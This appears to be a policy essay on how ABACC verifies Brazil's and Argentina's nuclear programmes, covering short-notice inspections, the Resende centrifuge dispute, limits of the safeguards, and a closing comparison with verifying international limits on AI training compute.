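Conversion plants change uranium from one chemical form to another, and fuel plants turn it into reactor fuel. Neither can enrich uranium, so inspectors worry more about material that passes through between visits than about a secret production run. An operator who knows the inspection date could also borrow material from another plant to fill a gap in the inventory.

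ABACC began short-notice random inspections at these plants in both countries in about 2008. Under the plans that Castro and colleagues described two years earlier, operators would have to submit a production programme at the start of the year and update it regularly. They would also declare what they made and what they shipped between conversion plants, fuel plants and reactors, and send this information to both agencies in encrypted form.

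The "mailbox" arrangement that the IAEA proposed works because the operator commits to a declaration before learning whether inspectors will come to check it. The operator would also have to keep material at the plant for a set period so that inspectors could still find what the declaration listed. Since inspectors might check any batch, a few random visits can give evidence about a whole year's production. An operator who falsified the declaration for one batch would risk an inspection before that batch left the plant.

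The two countries' fuel plants need different inspection schedules. Plants that supply reactors which refuel while running produce fuel continuously, so inspectors who arrive on a random date will usually find work in progress. Those that supply light-water reactors produce it in campaigns, and inspectors who ignored the production programme might find the machines idle.

Inspectors practise these inspections at real plants. ABACC's *Workshop on Inspection Procedures in Manufacturing Plants* (2017) describes courses at the Resende plant in Brazil and at CONUAR. In 2024, the agency trained 17 people in two similar workshops. The number of such inspections it makes is unclear because its annual report counts them together with ordinary interim inspections and short-notice visual checks. The combined total for 2024 was 47, including 27 in Brazil.

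### The screened centrifuges at Resende

If two hours' notice of an inspection is too short for an operator to conceal a diversion, it may also be too short to conceal legitimate trade secrets. This problem led to a public dispute between Brazil and the IAEA in 2004.

The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil was building a commercial enrichment plant at Resende with centrifuges designed by the navy. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* says Brazil believed that its design, which used two magnetic bearings instead of one, gave it a commercial advantage. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough to cover the machines when inspectors arrived, so it wanted to screen them permanently. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* says IAEA staff who visited in early 2004 found equipment behind walls and coverings.

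IAEA spokesperson Melissa Fleming said the agency needed to see the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert nuclear technology from the plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, so an exception for Brazil could have encouraged other countries to ask for one.

ABACC had reached its own agreement with Brazil in September 2003, before the dispute became public. Its Commission then asked a group of specialists in sensitive plants to review the plan. They met in February 2004 and recommended additional measures, which the Commission approved in April and Brazil accepted. Because its own experts asked for these additions, and its inspectors had nearly ten years' experience of surprise visits to the navy's smaller plant, the early agreement is weak evidence that ABACC was easier to satisfy than the IAEA.

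In October Brazil offered to let inspectors see the pipes and valves while panels hid the other parts of the centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Three IAEA experts spent a day at the plant on 19 October, and Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that officials from ABACC and the Brazilian nuclear commission also took part. In November the two agencies tested and approved a method that used photographs to check the design of the first cascade without anyone seeing the centrifuges.

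Later that month the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow credible inspections while protecting commercial secrets (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). Squassoni and Fite understood that Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module, which was to have four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The plan also added seals and surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

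Under this compromise, inspectors can still check the things that matter most for detecting weapons-grade production, as long as the panels do not hide any extra pipes. Seeing a bearing would help them judge how well a centrifuge works, but not what the plant is making. The pipes and valves show how the centrifuges connect, and samples show how far the operator has enriched the uranium. Inspectors can also look for the particles that weapons-grade production would leave.

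Inspectors have a harder time estimating how much a plant could produce if they do not know how efficient its machines are, and an underestimate would leave room for undeclared production. Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* raised a related objection, that a considerable amount of uranium could remain inside the equipment at a plant as large as Resende, and inspectors have to judge whether the amount makes sense. The same article argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where the centrifuge design came from than protecting an invention. Squassoni and Fite also mention persistent rumours of foreign technology, although Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. If the rumours were true, the screens would have hidden an embarrassing purchase, which is different from hiding a diversion.

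Some observers estimated in 2004 that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied. At that rate, producing the material for one bomb would take two months, and there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one of five random visits a year fell within that period. The panels therefore make the other checks more important, particularly the surveillance where gas enters and leaves.

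The agencies still give inspectors special training for these plants. In December 2025, six inspectors from ABACC and six from the IAEA took a course on Brazil's enrichment plants that ended with practical work at Resende. ABACC (2025) lists speakers from the plant's owner and the navy's technology centre, so organisations with secrets to protect now help train their inspectors.

Brazil's submarine programme raises a harder version of the same problem. At Resende, Brazil could hide the machines and still let inspectors measure the uranium, but the uranium in submarine fuel is itself part of the secret, so screening the equipment will not be enough. The IAEA (2024) reported that it had proposed technical measures to protect classified information about the fuel for the submarines and for a prototype reactor on land. Brazil gave both agencies updated design information for the prototype in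 September 2024, and they have continued to check the site against its declared design.

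## What the record since 1992 shows

The record of ABACC's routine, short-notice and unannounced visits covers more than thirty years. Marzo counted 11 inspections in 1992 and 144 in 1995, but his totals include visits to check a plant's design, which the agency now counts separately. The table lists inspections and design visits separately for every year.

| Year | Inspections | Design visits | Inspector-days, including design visits |
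|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| 1993 | 24 | 11 | 106 |
| 1994 | 113 | 73 | 562 |
| 1995 | 139 | 5 | 683 |
| 2024 | 112 | 61 | 543 |
| 2025 | 119 | Not given | Not given |

According to ABACC's website, there were 75 facilities in 2025. The agency had passed 1,000 inspections by 2000, 2,000 by 2009 and 3,000 by 2018, an average of about 110 a year.

The effort behind those inspections has varied more. It rose sharply in 2024 because of the spent fuel transfers at Angra 2. ABACC reports the increase over 2023 as nearly 40 percent in the Secretary's message but 60 percent in the executive summary. The summary also lists a 40 percent increase in the inspectors' total working time, so the message may have used the wrong number. If 60 percent is right, inspectors spent about 340 days in plants in 2023, half as many as in 1995.

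That drop does not necessarily mean weaker checking, because some of the work in 1994 and early 1995 was a one-time check of the inventories that the two countries first declared. Since then, the agencies have begun sharing equipment and monitoring some of it remotely. But the amount of material keeps growing, from 4,655 significant quantities at the end of 2024 to 4,780 a year later, so a constant number of inspector-days covers more material each year.

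### What a clean finding is worth

In its report for 2024, ABACC's Secretariat concluded that there was "no evidence of non-compliance" with the Bilateral Agreement. In the same report, Marzo, the Secretary, wrote that both countries had complied with all the agreement's terms. That is a stronger claim, and whether the lack of evidence supports it depends on how likely ABACC was to detect a violation.

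Suppose an outside observer thinks there is a chance *p* that a country is cheating, and that inspectors would catch a cheat with probability *d*. If inspectors never accuse an honest country, the chance of cheating after a clean report is:

P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the observer starts with a 10 percent estimate of the chance of cheating and inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, one clean report lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If inspectors catch only one in five, the report lowers it to about 8 percent. Ten clean years under the weaker system would also lower it to about 1 percent, but only if inspectors had an independent chance of detecting the cheating each year. Inspectors could miss a secret plant every year if they never visited it, and thirty clean reports would then lower the chance little more than one would.

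The value of *d* can be high for theft from a declared store, as in the example where checking 13 drums gave a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one, but it could be close to zero for a secret plant. Outsiders cannot work out a figure for either country, because ABACC publishes how many measurements it made but not what each inspection found, such as the size of the gaps in the material balances or the number of broken seals. There is also no publicly known case of ABACC catching a diversion from which to estimate its success rate.

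The IAEA's findings add some support. At the May 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Brazil (2026) cited the IAEA's consistent findings that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. These findings cover only declared material, and they are not fully independent of ABACC's because the two agencies share cameras and instruments.

Diplomatic praise is weaker evidence about detection. In *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025), the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations asked the General Assembly to admit ABACC as an observer. They cited a 2021 resolution, adopted by consensus, that called the agency a reference for good practice. The resolution shows that other governments value the arrangement, but it was not a technical audit.

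### An operator who refused

Marzo described one case in which inspectors found an anomaly at a plant and the operator refused to give them the information they asked for. The inspectors returned to headquarters and reported that they could not reach any conclusion about the plant's nuclear material.

Marzo described a case in which ABACC needed information to complete an inspection. Its evaluation officers told the Secretary, who faxed the four members of the Commission. The member from the foreign ministry of the country concerned told the foreign minister, who told the president. The president ordered the people responsible to provide the information. ABACC had it a week after the problem arose and could complete the inspection. Marzo did not name the country, plant or year.

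He contrasted this with the IAEA, where a problem goes to a Board of Governors that might not meet for three months and an anomaly could take years to resolve. The comparison somewhat overstates ABACC's advantage, because the IAEA's Board can hold special meetings. Still, an agency with four commissioners, two of them from foreign ministries, can reach a president quickly. Tropepi and Danese described much the same route in 2025.

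The case is good evidence that ABACC can overcome a stubborn operator when the government wants it to succeed, but it doesn't show what would happen if the president supported the operator's refusal. The other country would then learn of the problem through its own commissioners, but ABACC could not force the operator to answer. A week could also be too long if the plant had made highly enriched uranium, which could be made into weapon parts in one to three weeks.

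### Looking for what nobody has declared

ABACC has sometimes visited sites other than the declared plants. In the 1980s Argentina was building a large reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires that could have separated plutonium from spent fuel, but stopped construction. By the 1990s the site held no nuclear material, so Argentina did not have to give ABACC any information about it. ABACC asked to see it anyway, confirmed that construction had stopped, and found that workers had already dismantled some parts.

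Marzo thought two neighbours could arrange this kind of access more easily than an international agency could. He described it as unofficial consultation, which might involve the foreign ministries as well as safeguards staff. ABACC's Commission had also set up a group of enrichment experts from both countries. The group met about every six months to discuss safeguards at the enrichment plants, which also let the specialists hear about each other's work.

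Informal access depends on goodwill, and it had limits even in the 1990s, when relations were friendly. When asked whether the IAEA could inspect a centrifuge factory, Marzo replied that the two countries would consider a request to see a plant that might later hold nuclear material, such as an enrichment plant under construction, but would refuse access to a factory that would never hold any.

That refusal would leave an important gap. A country that wanted a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, and the easiest way to get them might be to make more than its declared plants used. Inspectors who see only the declared plants can't check for this, because they can't compare the number of centrifuges leaving the factory with the number installed.

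The IAEA designed the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, partly to close gaps of this kind. A country that accepts it must declare many nuclear-related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, and give inspectors wider access. The IAEA will state that *all* of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Without the protocol, its finding covers only declared material.

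Brazil and Argentina have both rejected the protocol, although Costa found in a University of Brasília dissertation that their motives in nuclear diplomacy diverged from the 2000s. In Costa's account, Brazil gave priority to technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted access to foreign markets.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, made that position easier to maintain. It tightened its rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology by requiring the buying country to have an Additional Protocol. But it also allowed sales to a country that did not yet have one if the country applied IAEA safeguards that included a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board, such as ABACC.

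The rule accepts such an arrangement "pending" the protocol, so it does not treat the two as equivalent. ABACC adds a second inspectorate for declared material, while the protocol mainly helps the IAEA find undeclared activity. The exception therefore makes more sense as a diplomatic compromise than as a technical judgment.

In May 2026, both governments were still resisting pressure to sign an Additional Protocol. Brazil told the NPT conference that the protocols were voluntary and that countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy could not depend on having one. Argentina (2026) asked the conference's drafters to add the word "voluntary" to the text and to delete a phrase urging countries to conclude a protocol "as soon as possible". In another statement, Argentina, which chairs the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2026, called ABACC's system more demanding than the NPT requires. The Nuclear Weapons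 Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear policies, recommends that Argentina conclude a protocol and bring it into force.

The two governments are right about the law, since the NPT requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement and nothing more. Argentina's comparison is also fair, because the treaty does not require a second inspectorate from a neighbouring country. But neither point addresses the concern about secret plants. ABACC's informal visits and the small size of the nuclear community give some protection against them, though much less than a legal right to inspect a centrifuge factory would.

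### Fuel for the submarine

Brazil's nuclear submarine would put some declared material beyond ordinary inspection as well. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets a country use safeguarded material for propulsion under "special procedures" that it must first arrange with the IAEA. The country must also promise not to use the material for weapons while those procedures apply.

The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) gives the history of the talks. Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to begin them and submitted a proposal in May 2022. Later that year, IAEA staff visited the plants involved and presented their own outline of possible measures. In September 2024, the IAEA, ABACC and Brazil tested a way to check the design of the land-based prototype reactor without exposing secrets. By then, Brazil's naval safety authority had issued a partial construction licence for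 the submarine.

When press reports in March 2024 said that France would continue to help with the submarine, the IAEA used France's Additional Protocol to ask it for any relevant information. France replied that its cooperation concerned the conventional components. Brazil has no Additional Protocol under which the IAEA could have asked it for the same kind of declaration.

In November 2025 a Japanese diplomat told the IAEA's Board that the technical talks had sped up (Shimizu 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). In May 2026 Brazil said consultations to develop the procedures were still under way and announced no agreement. Once the parties finish the arrangement, the IAEA's Director General must send it to the Board.

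Brazil argues that the programme poses no proliferation risk, because the submarine will carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. Low-enriched fuel makes misuse harder, since a country would have to enrich it further to make a bomb, but some risk remains because most of the enrichment work would already be done. The risk depends mainly on whether inspectors can confirm how much uranium goes into the reactor and that the same amount comes out, allowing for what the reactor burns.

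InDepthNews argues that the arrangements for Brazil and Australia, which is also acquiring nuclear submarines, will set precedents for countries such as Japan and South Korea. A weak arrangement could give other countries a legal way to remove nuclear material from inspection.

### Whether other rivals could copy ABACC

The argument for copying ABACC has four premises:

1. Brazil and Argentina distrusted each other's nuclear programmes.
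2. They opened their plants to each other's inspectors, and neither is known to have built a bomb.
3. The inspections were a large part of the reason.
4. Other rivals could create the conditions that made the inspections work.

The first two premises are sound. The third is doubtful because relations had improved before the inspections began. The two countries had shown each other their enrichment plants years before ABACC existed. Governments willing to do that may already have decided against building a bomb. If so, ABACC could confirm that decision and make it harder to reverse, but did not cause it.

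ABACC may still help Brazil and Argentina trust each other when governments change. Marzo said in the 1990s that he did not know what would happen if relations went bad, and they have been mildly tested in the 2020s. *Hacia una autonomía estratégica regional* (Bachelin Sena, 2026) describes a strong ideological and personal divide between Presidents Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Javier Milei of Argentina. In August 2026 Argentina's ambassador to Brazil went home amid the tension, according to a headline alongside NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026).

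ABACC kept working during the presidents' quarrel. It trained ten new Argentine inspectors in Buenos Aires that October, and on 3 November officials from both foreign ministries and both nuclear regulators met the IAEA at ABACC's headquarters in Rio. But the quarrel was about ideology, and the agency would have much more trouble surviving if either country suspected the other of building a bomb.

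The fourth premise depends partly on how similar the rivals are. In the mid-1990s ABACC inspected 37 sites in Argentina and 30 in Brazil. Both countries had enrichment technology to protect and neither had a nuclear weapon, so each gave up about as much secrecy as it gained in information. They could also use the simple rule that any bomb was a violation.

Unlike Brazil and Argentina, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, but they do not inspect each other's installations. An agency like ABACC for India and Pakistan would have to exempt the weapons programmes or find a way to count warheads without revealing their design.

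Bachelin Sena considers whether Brazil and Argentina could use ABACC as a model for a joint agency on lithium, niobium and other critical minerals. He concludes that they could not simply transfer it. ABACC rested on both countries' equal and vital interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race, whereas in minerals they compete for investment and profit. He also notes Argentine worries that Brazil, with its larger economy, would dominate a joint body. If he is right, shared institutions and habits are not enough to make the model work in another field.

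Two further conditions are technical. Inspectors can measure the mass of nuclear material, and any loss reduces the mass left at the plant. The IAEA also takes part as an outsider, which gives other countries a reason to believe the results. Without an outside inspectorate, two rivals might reassure each other but would have trouble convincing anyone else.

An agreement to limit AI would meet these conditions less well. Suppose two countries agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computation. Inspectors could count the specialised chips in declared data centres, much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor, and could put seals on idle machines. They could even attempt a kind of material balance:

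Unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours in the period) − declared use − idle time

A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips would have 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A 1 percent error in the records would leave 720,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough to run 1,000 chips for the whole month. Confirming what the chips had been doing would be a larger problem for inspectors. In this respect a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, where the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work, than a store of drums.

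A finished model is even harder to account for, because someone can copy it and leave the original intact. An inspector would find no shortage, as there would be if someone had taken uranium from a drum.

Secret data centres would raise the same difficulty as secret enrichment plants. Inspectors would want to follow chips from the factory to see whether any had gone missing, and Marzo expected Brazil and Argentina to refuse that kind of access for centrifuges. ABACC's practice of sending engineers from the other country's industry would also be riskier. An engineer who sees a centrifuge still has to learn how to manufacture it, but one who learns a new AI training method might be able to use it within weeks.

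Surprise inspections would be easier to adapt to data centres, because the odds of catching a violation are calculated the same way as for an enrichment plant. Inspectors who made five random visits a year would have a 60 percent chance of catching a forbidden two-month training run, provided they could recognise it.
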